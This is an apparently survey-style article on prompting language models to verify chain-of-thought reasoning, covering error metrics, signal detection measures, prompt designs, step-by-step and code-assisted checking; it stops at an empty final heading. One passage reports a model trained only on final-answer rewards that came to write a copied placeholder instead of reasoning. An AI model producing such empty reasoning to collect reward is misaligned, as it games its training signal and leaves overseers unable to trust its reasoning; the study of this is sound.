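# Language models as verifiers of chain-of-thought reasoning: prompts, partial traces and known biases

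## What a verifier is asked to judge, and how its errors are counted

Large language models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they give an answer. Researchers call this writing a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. A second model, the verifier, can then judge the trace that the first model, the generator, wrote. One model can also check its own work. The verifier gives a verdict of accept or flag, sometimes with a score or the number of the first wrong step. Developers use these verdicts to choose among candidate solutions and to reward models during training. Evaluators use them to grade solutions that people don't have time to read.

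Suppose pens cost $3 each and Mara buys four with a $20 note. Asked how much change she gets, a generator writes: "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 14 dollars. 20 − 14 = 6. The answer is 6." The first step is wrong, since 4 × 3 is 12, and the right answer is 8. The second step is harder to classify, because the subtraction is correct but uses the wrong total from the first step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *ProcessBench*, for which human experts checked 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems step by step. They argue that the correctness of later steps becomes debatable once a trace has gone wrong, so they asked only for the earliest error.

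### Three questions about one trace

"Is this solution correct?" can mean that the final answer is right, that every step is valid, or that the answer follows from the steps. In the trace above, the final answer is wrong and not every step is valid, but the answer does follow from the steps, because the faulty steps lead to 6. Other traces for the same problem get different verdicts on these three questions.

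| Trace | Final answer right? | Every step valid? | Answer follows from the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 14; 20 − 14 = 6; answer 6 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 × 3 = 14; 20 − 14 = 8; answer 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8; answer 6 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 × 3 = 14; 20 − 14 = 6; answer 8 | Yes | No | No |

If every step in a solution is valid and the answer follows from the steps, the answer should be correct. When a checker finds no error in a solution whose answer disagrees with the answer key, either the checker has missed an error or the key is wrong. In fewer than 1% of cases, the experts working for Zheng and colleagues found no error in such a solution, and the team discarded those solutions.

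The second row, a right answer with a faulty step, is far more common. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% for grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset), 18.8% for competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% for two olympiad-level sets. The generators were open models from 2024, so the percentages are no guide to current systems. The increase with difficulty is more useful, and it held for all the generators in the study.

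A faulty step in a trace that reaches the right answer may not matter to someone who only wants the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that such a step can do damage when people use the trace itself for debugging or teaching, or when an agent acts on it.

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), found that researchers define a valid step in different ways. Some count a step as valid if the earlier steps entail it, others if it merely does not contradict them, and in mathematics usually if the calculation is correct. The survey separates validity from groundedness, which is whether a step respects the facts in the question, and from coherence. A trace that wrongly prices the pens at $4 and then calculates correctly is ungrounded, while a step that adds 42 to 16 is incoherent if nothing earlier explains the 42. The ProcessBench annotators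 used a broader notion of error, which could include a missing condition or justification as well as bad algebra and bad logic. Two verifiers may therefore disagree about a trace because they use different definitions.

The third question, whether the answer follows from the reasoning, is now also measured separately. A judging prompt in *SAIL-RL* (2025) tells the judge to ignore whether the reasoning is true, so a trace that claims 1 + 1 = 3 and answers 3 passes. *CORA* (2026) is slightly stricter and also fails an answer if the reasoning offers no real evidence for it. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) divides the failures into types. In a reversal, the reasoning reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another. In an abandonment, the answer ignores a consideration that the reasoning raised. A trace can also contain too little reasoning to have produced such a specific answer.

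Such mismatches arise in practice. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that models that handle both images and text contradict their own reasoning more often after reinforcement learning. Researchers also create mismatches on purpose. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) takes correct worked solutions and replaces only the closing line with a wrong answer, as in the third row of the table.

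None of this shows whether the trace records how the generator actually reached its answer. Many researchers call that property faithfulness, but Lee and Hockenmaier found that the word more often means logical consistency.

### From trained verifiers to prompted ones

The first verifiers of this kind were trained for the job. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and trained a model to estimate whether a solution was correct. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score, which helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The training labels depended only on the final answer, so flawed reasoning that reached the right number counted as correct, as the team acknowledged. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini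 and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers to write out a check before answering "Yes" or "No", and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each before a discount, but the solution charges $10 for the pair. A conventional scoring verifier gave that solution 0.999. The generative verifier noted in its written check that the solution had missed the word "each", and gave it 0.0015.

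In that study, trained verifiers still beat prompted ones, which are off-the-shelf models given the problem and the trace with instructions to judge them. ProcessBench, published the same year, found the opposite. On its 0-to-100 scale, the best existing trained step scorer averaged 42.1, and one that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels reached 56.5. With prompting alone, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early model built to reason at length, scored 87.9. Trained scorers later improved. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) collects results in which one scored 73.5, above GPT-4o but still well below o1-mini. The comparison was uneven, because these trained scorers had at most 8 billion parameters and several of the stronger prompted models had around 70 billion.

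Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a prompted model can reason about a step before giving a verdict. The second is that many trained scorers learned from automatic labels, which rate a step by how often it leads to the right final answer. These labels depend on the generator that produced the traces, and they can be high for traces that reach the right answer by luck. Convenience must also have played a part, because a prompted verifier needs no labelled data and its user can change the standard by rewriting a sentence (see the next section). *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes using strong verifiers, typically closed frontier models, as common practice.

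### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a verifier is given 1,000 traces, 700 of them correct and 300 wrong. It accepts 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented, but they describe a recognisable type of verifier, one that rarely rejects a correct trace but accepts many wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 700 correct traces | 665 | 35 false alarms |
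| 300 wrong traces | 120 false acceptances | 180 |

A false acceptance is a wrong trace that the verifier accepts, and a false alarm is a correct trace that it flags. Here the verifier accepts 120 of 300 wrong traces, a false-acceptance rate of 40%, and flags 35 of 700 correct traces, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 845 out of 1,000, or 84.5%. Precision is the share of accepted traces that are correct, here 665 out of 785, or 84.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct traces accepted (95%) and the share of wrong traces flagged (60%), which is 77.5%.

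On the same data, a verifier that accepts everything would have 70% accuracy and 70% precision, and would never raise a false alarm. Only its balanced accuracy, 50%, would show that it does no better than a coin toss. The 84.5% above should therefore be compared with 70%, which makes it much less impressive.

Accuracy and precision also depend on the proportion of correct traces. If the original verifier judged 300 correct traces and 700 wrong ones, its precision would fall to 50.4% and its accuracy to 70.5%, even though it would accept each kind of trace at the same rate as before. Balanced accuracy would stay at 77.5%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the measure for this reason, and also argue that it suits comparisons between generators. The verifier in the example accepts 78.5% of traces when 70% are correct. If a better generator got 80% right,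 the verifier would accept 84%, so a true gain of ten points would appear as 5.5. The shrinkage factor, 0.55, is the acceptance rate on correct traces minus the rate on wrong ones, and balanced accuracy is a rescaling of that difference. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy found the best one for ranking models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy. Someone who sees only the accepted traces may reasonably care more about precision. The amount by which precision exceeds the generator's unaided 70% success rate resembles what Zhou and colleagues measure as "verification gain".

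Papers disagree about which outcome is the "positive" one. For Zhou and colleagues, a true positive is a correct response that the verifier accepts. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of error-finding in financial statements, a positive is a flagged error. A "false positive" is therefore a false acceptance under the first convention and a false alarm under the second. The F1 score, a common summary that combines precision with the share of positives found, also depends on this choice. For the 1,000 traces, it is 89.6% if accepted correct traces are the positives and 69.9% if flagged errors are. Zheng and colleagues use "F1" for the harmonic mean of the accuracies on correct and on wrong traces. That would be 73.5% here, and lower in practice, because ProcessBench also requires the verifier to find the right step. Papers can avoid this confusion by naming the event, either a wrong trace accepted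 or a correct trace flagged.

All these counts depend on which of the three questions defines "correct". Suppose the 700 correct traces were labelled by their final answers, and 100 of them contain a bad step but are accepted at the same 95% rate as the rest. If every step must be valid, 400 traces are wrong and the verifier has accepted 215 of them. With the same verdicts, its false-acceptance rate rises from 40% to 54% and its balanced accuracy falls from 77.5% to 70.6%.

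### Discrimination and threshold

A verifier can do badly because it cannot tell good traces from bad, or because it can but flags too seldom or too often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the study of perception, separates the two. The theory supposes that each trace gives the verifier some amount of evidence of an error, and that the verifier flags the trace when the evidence passes a threshold. Evidence from wrong traces forms one bell curve and evidence from correct traces another, lower down. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), the measure of discrimination. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks is c. The formulas, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain them, need only two rates:

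d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of wrong traces flagged, F is the share of correct traces flagged, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. In the example, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9 and c is about +0.7. With a flagged error as the signal, a positive c means the verifier is lenient toward the trace. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) follow this convention in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, and warn that signal detection texts call the same setting "conservative", meaning slow to report a signal. If an accepted correct trace were the signal, d′ would stay the same and c would be −0.7.

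Moving the threshold to the midpoint, with discrimination unchanged, shows how much of the verifier's record comes from leniency.

| | Example verifier | Same d′, threshold at midpoint | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-acceptance rate | 40% | 17% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 17% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 82.9% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 82.9% | 50% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 91.9% | 70% |

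With a stricter verifier, balanced accuracy and precision improve, but plain accuracy falls slightly because the verifier rejects more correct traces, which outnumber the wrong ones. Balanced accuracy therefore still depends on the verifier's threshold, even though it doesn't depend on the mix of correct and wrong traces.

A single accuracy score can also hide which kind of error a model tends to make. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a neighbouring task, deciding whether to call a software tool. Two models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time. Verifiers can likewise err by flagging everything as well as by accepting everything. In *FinVerBench*, under one fixed checklist prompt, nine of fourteen model runs flagged between 95% and 100% of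 the error-free statements.

The formulas don't work at these extremes because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. Psychologists solve this by adding half a count to the empty cell, as in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, an experiment on mental imagery. For the verifier that accepts all 1,000 traces, the correction gives a c of about 3 and a d′ of about 0.25. This d′ reflects only the unequal numbers of correct and wrong traces, since a verifier that accepts every trace does not discriminate between them.

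A more general weakness of d′ is that it assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that if the widths differ, d′ changes with the threshold, and accept-or-flag verdicts alone cannot reveal the problem. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the assumption on three small open models answering factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions. Judging a trace is a different task, so the result may not carry over, but a small difference in d′ between a very lenient verifier and a very strict one is weak evidence that either discriminates better. The false-acceptance and false-alarm rates require no assumption about bell curves.

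## How verification prompts are built

A prompted verifier's standard for what counts as an error comes only from its prompt and its earlier training. For the pens problem in the previous section, the prompt might have six parts. A user can change any of them without changing the reasoning being checked.

| Part | Example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You are a careful grader of school mathematics. | The kind of judge the model imitates |
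| Problem | Pens cost $3 each. Mara buys four with a $20 note. How much change does she get? | The facts available for checking the steps |
| Trace | Step 1: 4 × 3 = 14. Step 2: 20 − 14 = 6. Answer: 6. | What the verifier judges, and in what units |
| Definition of an error | Count wrong arithmetic, misused facts and missing steps. Ignore typos. | The standard |
| Checking instructions | Check every step in order before you decide. | How much the verifier works out before its verdict |
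| Output format | End with "Yes" or "No". | What software can read |

The definition of an error is the easiest part of a verification prompt to leave out, and without it the verifier uses its own. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count reasoning as correct only if it is both logically accurate and complete, so a gap is an error even when every written line is true. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, separate the search for errors from the standard for passing. Their verifier first reports every objection it finds in a proof, which can include typos and harmless ambiguities. A second call to the model, the calibrator, then decides whether the proof passes, based on this list and a plain-language description of how strict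 to be.

The output format matters because software has to extract the verdict. If a verifier ends with "Yes, apart from step 1", a program that looks for the word "Yes" records an acceptance. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) recommends that researchers who claim a trace is correct also report the extractor and the version of the verifier they used.

### Yes or no, with or without a written check

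The shortest prompt contains the problem and the solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", which is the wording Zhang and colleagues used in *Generative Verifiers*. The verifier replies with one word. The question covers only the final answer, so a verifier that takes it literally should accept a trace that reaches the correct $8 through two wrong steps. The verifier also can't write out any reasoning before it answers, so it must notice that 4 × 3 isn't 14 in the same pass that produces the word. A user who gets a "No" doesn't learn which step caused it.

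A small change in a prompt's wording can change what the verifier is asked to judge. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) asks its verifier "Is the solving process correct?", which is about the steps. However, it scores the verifier by whether the solutions it picks have the right final answer, so the verifier gets no credit for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps. Wen and colleagues avoid this mismatch by judging the answer and the reasoning separately and counting an attempt as a success only if both are correct.

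The written check that Zhang and colleagues put before the verdict gives the verifier room to work. In paraphrase, the format is:

> Let's verify step by step. For each step, copy it, write the result you would expect, and mark it correct or incorrect. Then answer: is the answer correct (Yes/No)?

In one example, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the problem is to find what percentage of the time she spent editing. The solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and gets 12%. The written check converts the 90 minutes to 1.5 hours, gets 20% and ends in "No".

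In 2024 results, most of the improvement came from having the verifier write out its check. Verifiers that gave only a one-word verdict did about as well as conventional scorers, or slightly better. When verifiers that wrote out their checks chose among solutions sampled from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. On the harder MATH competition problems, which they had not trained on, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%, and they matched the conventional scorer's result with 6.4 times fewer candidate solutions. These verifiers were small models trained to verify solutions. Many current models reason at length without such training, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

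The step checks and the closing question can conflict. Suppose the trace contains 4 × 3 = 14, then 20 − 14 = 8, and gives 8 as the answer. A careful check marks both steps incorrect, but the closing question is about the answer, which is right. The prompt doesn't specify which should determine the verdict. A check can also be worthless even when its verdict is right. To build their training data, Zhang and colleagues considered keeping every generated check whose verdict matched the truth, but found that many of these were still poor, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. They got better checks by showing the model a reference solution while it wrote them, although the finished verifier was not given one.

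### Naming the first wrong step

ProcessBench, the benchmark of human-checked solutions from the previous section, asks for a location. Fang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Graph of Verification*, use its format, which comes down to this:

> Here are a problem and a solution in numbered paragraphs. Return the number of the first paragraph that contains an error, or −1 if there is none.

When a prompt requires the number of the first incorrect paragraph, the verifier has to judge whether every step is valid, and its reply shows a user where to look. But the location of an error is sometimes debatable. If paragraph 2 omits a condition and paragraph 4 relies on the omission, two sensible verifiers may name different paragraphs. The scoring treats a wrong paragraph number the same as accepting the flawed solution, so a verifier that locates 60% of errors does not necessarily accept the other 40% of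 flawed solutions. The reply also doesn't cover the steps after the first error or whether the final answer follows from them.

### Turning verdicts into scores

A plain verdict is enough for grading one solution. A system that picks the best of 32 has to rank them, and "Yes" to nine of them doesn't help much. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could write. The simplest score is therefore the probability of "Yes":

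score = p(Yes | problem, trace, question)

With a written check, this probability depends on what the check happened to find, and a second check of the same trace may find something else. Zhang and colleagues sample K checks, v₁ to v_K, and average:

score = (1/K) × [p(Yes | problem, trace, v₁, question) + … + p(Yes | problem, trace, v_K, question)]

Suppose a verifier checks the pens trace four times. In three checks, it detects that 4 × 3 is 12 and gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01. In the fourth, it misses the error and gives 0.96. The average is 1.04/4 = 0.26, so a system that accepts anything above 0.5 flags the trace. If the system had used only one of these checks, picked at random, it would have had a one-in-four chance of accepting the trace.

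Zhang and colleagues used 32 checks. One of their wrong algebra solutions still averaged 0.438, so many of those checks probably missed the mistake.

Averaging removes only errors that differ between checks. If the verifier tends to misread the price as $3.50, which would make 14 the right total, all four checks may come out near 0.95, and increasing K would not correct the average.

Barkallah and colleagues combine checks more strictly, accepting a proof only if every run accepts it. Extra runs can only add flags, so they reduce false acceptances but increase false alarms. The number of runs can therefore be used to set the threshold for acceptance.

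### Rubrics and numerical scales

Instead of a word, a prompt can ask for a number. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, show the verifier two attempts at the same task:

> You are an expert reviewer in this field. Here are the criteria, the task, and attempts A and B. Analyse each attempt carefully, then score each from 1 (incorrect) through 10 (borderline) to 20 (correct).

A prompt can also ask for a score from 0 to 100, but intermediate scores on any such scale are ambiguous. A 70 might mean that the trace is probably right, or that it is certainly wrong but most of its steps are sound, and these call for different decisions. The criteria in the prompt determine what the score measures.

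Models also tend to reuse the same few scores. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out in a computer's command line, an ordinary judge gave a successful and a failed attempt the same score in 26.7% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce such ties by using the expected score, which is the average of all possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that on a scale of 1 to 5 a verifier gives attempt A a 60% chance of a 5, 30% of a 4 and 10% of a 3, and gives attempt B 50%, 20% and 30%. An ordinary judge would most likely report 5 for both, but the expected scores are 4.5 for A and 4.2 for B, so A ranks higher.

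The full formula averages this expected score over C criteria and K repeated checks:

R = (1/CK) × Σ over criteria × Σ over checks × Σ over scores of [p(score) × value of score]

In practice the team replaces the numbers with letters, so that each score is a single token whose probability can be read. This would be harder with a 0-to-100 scale, since some models split a number like 85 into two tokens.

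In one example, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The successful attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results, while the failed one made its comparison on an altered copy of the database. The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reliably spotted this difference but described it as minor. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary judge scored the attempts equally 88 times and favored the successful one 12 times. Breaking those ties at random would have given about 56 correct choices. Expected scores on the same five-point scale removed the ties and gave 69 correct choices and 31 wrong ones, and a 20-point scale gave 77 and 23. Expected scores therefore recover real information, but also a good deal of noise that the ties had hidden.

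The gains across many pairs were modest. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% with 20 score tokens instead of one, and from 74.7% to 77.5% with 16 checks instead of one.

The third improvement was a rubric in which Kwok and colleagues split "correct" into three criteria: whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. With all three criteria, the verifier preferred the successful attempt 78.3% of the time, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone and 50% for chance.

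A rubric can have two flaws that no model can fix. It leaves out anything not listed in its criteria, and averaging allows high scores to offset a failure that should be fatal. For example, an attempt that scores 1 for meeting the requirements and 20 on each of the other two criteria averages 13.7, well above "borderline". For reasoning traces, a rubric could at least have separate scores for the answer, the steps and the link between them, and a user who needs all three to be good could take the lowest score instead of the average.

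The gain from using the verifier to choose a solution varied by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of tasks with a single attempt and 86.5% when the verifier chose among five attempts. Perfect choices would have given 92.1%, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it achieved about a quarter. The improvement was much larger on AIME, an American mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 71.5% to 90.0%. But an ordinary judge that scored one solution at a time reached 83.3%, so most of that improvement came from having a verifier at all rather than from better scoring.

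The method needs token probabilities, which the providers of some leading models don't release, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and supply the probabilities. With one check, this combination was right on 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. Gemini alone was right on 74.7%, so part of the gain probably came from combining two models rather than from the finer scoring.

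### Following the steps without solving the problem

A capable verifier may solve the problem itself and compare answers. This works well for finding wrong answers, but it doesn't check the steps, even if the prompt asks for that, and it fails on problems the verifier can't solve. A prompt can therefore tell the model not to solve the problem. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) includes this instruction in a preparatory prompt that only extracts the facts of the problem.

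A verification prompt can't forbid all calculation, because checking 4 × 3 = 14 requires working out 4 × 3. It can forbid solving the problem by a separate route, but a separate route is sometimes the easiest way to notice that a tidy solution has overlooked a condition.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, go further and make the verifier a mere follower of instructions:

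> Follow the reasoning exactly, step by step, without assumptions or outside knowledge, and return the answer it leads to. If you can't, reply "no answer found".

One method first deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the trace. The verifier then follows the remaining steps twice, once with the original question in the prompt and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the verifier returns the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that complete reasoning should lead to its answer without the question.

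This is the only design in this section devoted entirely to checking whether an answer follows from the steps. The original pens trace should pass. To also catch a trace with the same steps but the answer 8, a user has to compare the verifier's answer with the generator's, since the score doesn't include this comparison.

A high score is weak evidence because a trace can pass with necessary steps missing, which is why Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive. A strong verifier can inadvertently fill a gap despite the instruction. The deletion is also crude. It leaves "half a dozen" when the answer is 6, and it could delete the number of pens if the answer were 4. Taken literally, the formula gives a full score to a trace that produces "no answer found" twice, so a user should count that reply as a failure.

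A low score is more informative. The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of task, rewarding only correct final answers, and the score fell on 17 of them. In an extreme case, a small Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, a placeholder it had copied from its instructions.

### Splitting the trace into pieces

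All the prompts so far show the verifier the whole trace. The alternative is to cut the trace into pieces, work out which pieces depend on which, and judge each one from its premises. Fang and colleagues state the rule compactly:

step is valid = (every step it depends on is valid) and (the step follows from them)

By this rule, the second step in the pens trace is invalid because it depends on a wrong step. In practice, the check stops at the first step that fails.

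The clearest evidence for judging steps separately comes from an artificial task. Fang and colleagues started with a row of four-digit numbers, added neighbouring pairs to make a shorter row, and repeated this until one number remained. They then changed a digit in one of the sums in about half the cases. With two starting numbers there is one addition, and Qwen2.5-72B scored above 98 out of 100 whether or not it saw everything at once. With eight starting numbers there are 28 additions. The model scored 49.5 when it judged them together, even though it was prompted to examine each equation, and 98.1 when it judged them one at a time.

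Ordinary solutions don't divide so neatly. For ProcessBench, the team had the verifier judge one paragraph at a time and showed it all the earlier paragraphs. This did better than PARC, which first tries to extract the minimum premises for each step, presumably because a verifier can't judge a step properly if a necessary premise is missing. It also beat the benchmark's published results for whole-trace checking in most cases, although some of that gain came from a change in strictness.

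| Model and problems | Method | Correct traces accepted | First errors located | Harmonic mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH | Whole trace | 91.9% | 45.3% | 60.7 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH | By paragraph | 90.3% | 64.4% | 75.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, olympiad | Whole trace | 90.0% | 30.9% | 46.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, olympiad | By paragraph | 64.6% | 57.0% | 60.5 | 60.8 |

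Qwen found many more errors and rejected hardly any more correct solutions. Llama's harmonic mean, the benchmark's usual score, rose by 14.5 points, but its plain average barely changed because a rise in false alarms mostly offset the drop in missed errors.

Splitting a trace into steps and checking each one gives the verifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in about a third of correct 20-step traces.

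Barkallah and colleagues split mathematical proofs into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. In one olympiad proof, an early result established that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. The proof later used this result as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. The verifier caught the error when a short prompt put the two statements side by side. On 16 research-level proofs with 24 errors identified by expert referees, the method found 66% of the errors in one run, compared with 54% for a prompt containing the whole proof, a difference of about three errors. The precision of the two methods was about the same. On a larger set of competition proofs, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer sound steps.

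### Handing the arithmetic to code

Once a trace is split into pieces, a language model doesn't have to judge every piece. Code can check calculations, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* lists other mechanical checks, such as replaying the tool calls in an agent's trace. VeryTrace, by Zhong and colleagues, combines code with prompts and would check the pens trace roughly as follows.

1. A model reads the problem without the trace and lists the facts: four pens, $3 each, a $20 note. It can't adjust the facts to suit the reasoning, because it hasn't seen the reasoning.
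2. A model then reads the trace and rewrites it as typed steps. The first becomes a calculation, cost = 4 × 3, with a claimed result of 14.
3. Code confirms that each step relies only on earlier ones, and runs the calculations. It gets 12, not 14, and reports an error in the first step.
4. Where a step is a deduction in words, a model gets the premises, the claim and the rule of inference, and judges only whether the claim follows.
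5. A last prompt tells the model to assume that all the earlier claims are valid, and asks whether the conclusion follows from them.

VeryTrace uses separate prompts to check whether the steps are valid and whether the answer follows from them. Few other designs separate these checks. When VeryTrace finds an error, it sends a report to the generator, which tries again.

The code reliably checks arithmetic, but nothing else. If a trace wrongly adds the number of pens to the price and writes 4 + 3 = 7, it passes because the sum is correct. The last prompt may not expose the mistake either, since it includes an instruction to treat earlier claims as valid. The verdict also applies to the rewritten trace, so if the model corrects 14 to 12 while rewriting, the original error is hidden. The protection from step 1 is also incomplete, because the rewriting prompt includes an instruction to add any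 further assumptions found in the trace to the list of premises. Only another model's judgement can then prevent steps from relying on a false assumption.

Zhong and colleagues tested the verifier on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. It accepted 9.7% of the wrong traces and flagged 11.4% of the correct ones as wrong, for a balanced accuracy of about 89%. The two rates are close, so the verifier has no marked bias toward accepting or rejecting traces. But these are the benchmark's easiest problems, and the team gives no result for the same model with a plain prompt, so it is unclear how much the elaborate procedure adds.

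A separate comparison suggests how much the code contributes. The full system solved 27 of 30 AIME problems with code and 25 with a language model doing all the checks. On the largest robot-planning task, the success rates were 82% with code and 77% without it. On puzzles about family relationships, where code could handle only 2.8% of the calculation checks, the difference was 1.5 points.

The verifier in *AgentV-RL* decides when to run code. It checks a solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the answer, to catch solutions that look sound but break a condition of the problem. A 4-billion-parameter model trained to do this got 79.0% of a set of MATH problems right when choosing among 128 solutions, against 72.4% for a model of the same family and size that lacked this training and reasoned only in text. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the code from that of the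 training.

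## Experiments that change only the instructions or the context

If a verifier judges the same labelled traces under two prompts, any systematic difference in its verdicts comes from the prompts. Any claim that one prompt is better needs both the verifier's miss rate and its false-alarm rate. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of wrong traces flagged from 60% to 83%. If the false-alarm rate also rises from 5% to 17%, the verifier has only become stricter, as in the first section's example. If that rate stays at 5%, the verifier has become better at telling correct traces from wrong ones.

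### Comparing answers and rewriting traces

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem, check each solution 50 times, and return the one with the best average score. On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions reached the right answer, 601, and it passed 98% of its checks. A majority vote would have returned a wrong answer given by 124 solutions, none of which passed more than 36% of its checks.

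Several solutions with different answers often scored almost equally well. The model then compared them in pairs. The comparison prompt instructs it to read both solutions sentence by sentence, list where they disagree, trace each disagreement to its source and decide which side is right. Language models often overlook an error unless something indicates where it is, as a disagreement between two solutions does. The table gives the number of problems solved.

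| Problems | Most common answer | Separate checks only | Checks and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500) | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 (15) | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, checking each solution separately did slightly worse than taking the most common answer. The top three solutions to each problem had an average score of nearly 90%, so the model was accepting almost all of the top solutions. When it compares two solutions, it can't accept both, so its leniency no longer matters. The improvement from comparisons is therefore probably in discrimination between correct and incorrect solutions. Each comparison was repeated 100 times, which took extra computation, and every figure comes from a single run. Comparisons also don't help when both solutions contain the same mistake.

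Comparing solutions also doesn't help much if the model is a poor judge to begin with. Zhao and colleagues used cases left over from their experiments to build a set of hard pairs, each with one right and one wrong solution. They gave other models, all now old, a short prompt that suggested looking for disagreements. GPT-4o picked the right solution 43.2% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56.1% and o1-preview 84.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Taking a majority of five attempts lowered GPT-4o's score to 35.4%, because repetition makes a biased judgement more consistent.

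A chain of thought is a good way to find an answer, but the team argues that it is hard to check. The rewriting prompt therefore has the verifier recast the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs before looking for errors. While rewriting, the verifier must presume that the solution is right. It then lists suspicious claims. It may call a claim a fatal error only after it has confirmed that the final answer depends on the claim, tried and failed to prove the claim, and proved a corrected version.

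Zhao and colleagues compared four versions of this prompt on 1,080 solutions to 54 MATH problems and 120 solutions to six AIME problems.

| Prompt | MATH: false alarms | MATH: false acceptances | AIME: false alarms | AIME: false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 14% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| Shortened | 17% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| No rewriting | 16% | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Pieces checked in separate conversations | 19% | 23% | 11% | 14% |

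The team checked each solution 20 times and rejected it if the number of objections passed a cut-off, which was chosen to make the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection about equal. This removes most differences in strictness, so the results mainly measure how well the verifier tells correct solutions from incorrect ones. By this measure, rewriting helped a little on MATH, about as much as the minor instructions that the shortened prompt left out. The gain on AIME was larger but is based on six problems. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting helps a verifier find faulty steps.

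Checking the pieces in separate conversations gave the worst results. It increased both false rejections and false acceptances, so excessive strictness can't be the whole explanation. Fang and colleagues got better results by judging one paragraph at a time, perhaps because their verifier still saw all the earlier paragraphs.

### Different wordings of the same request

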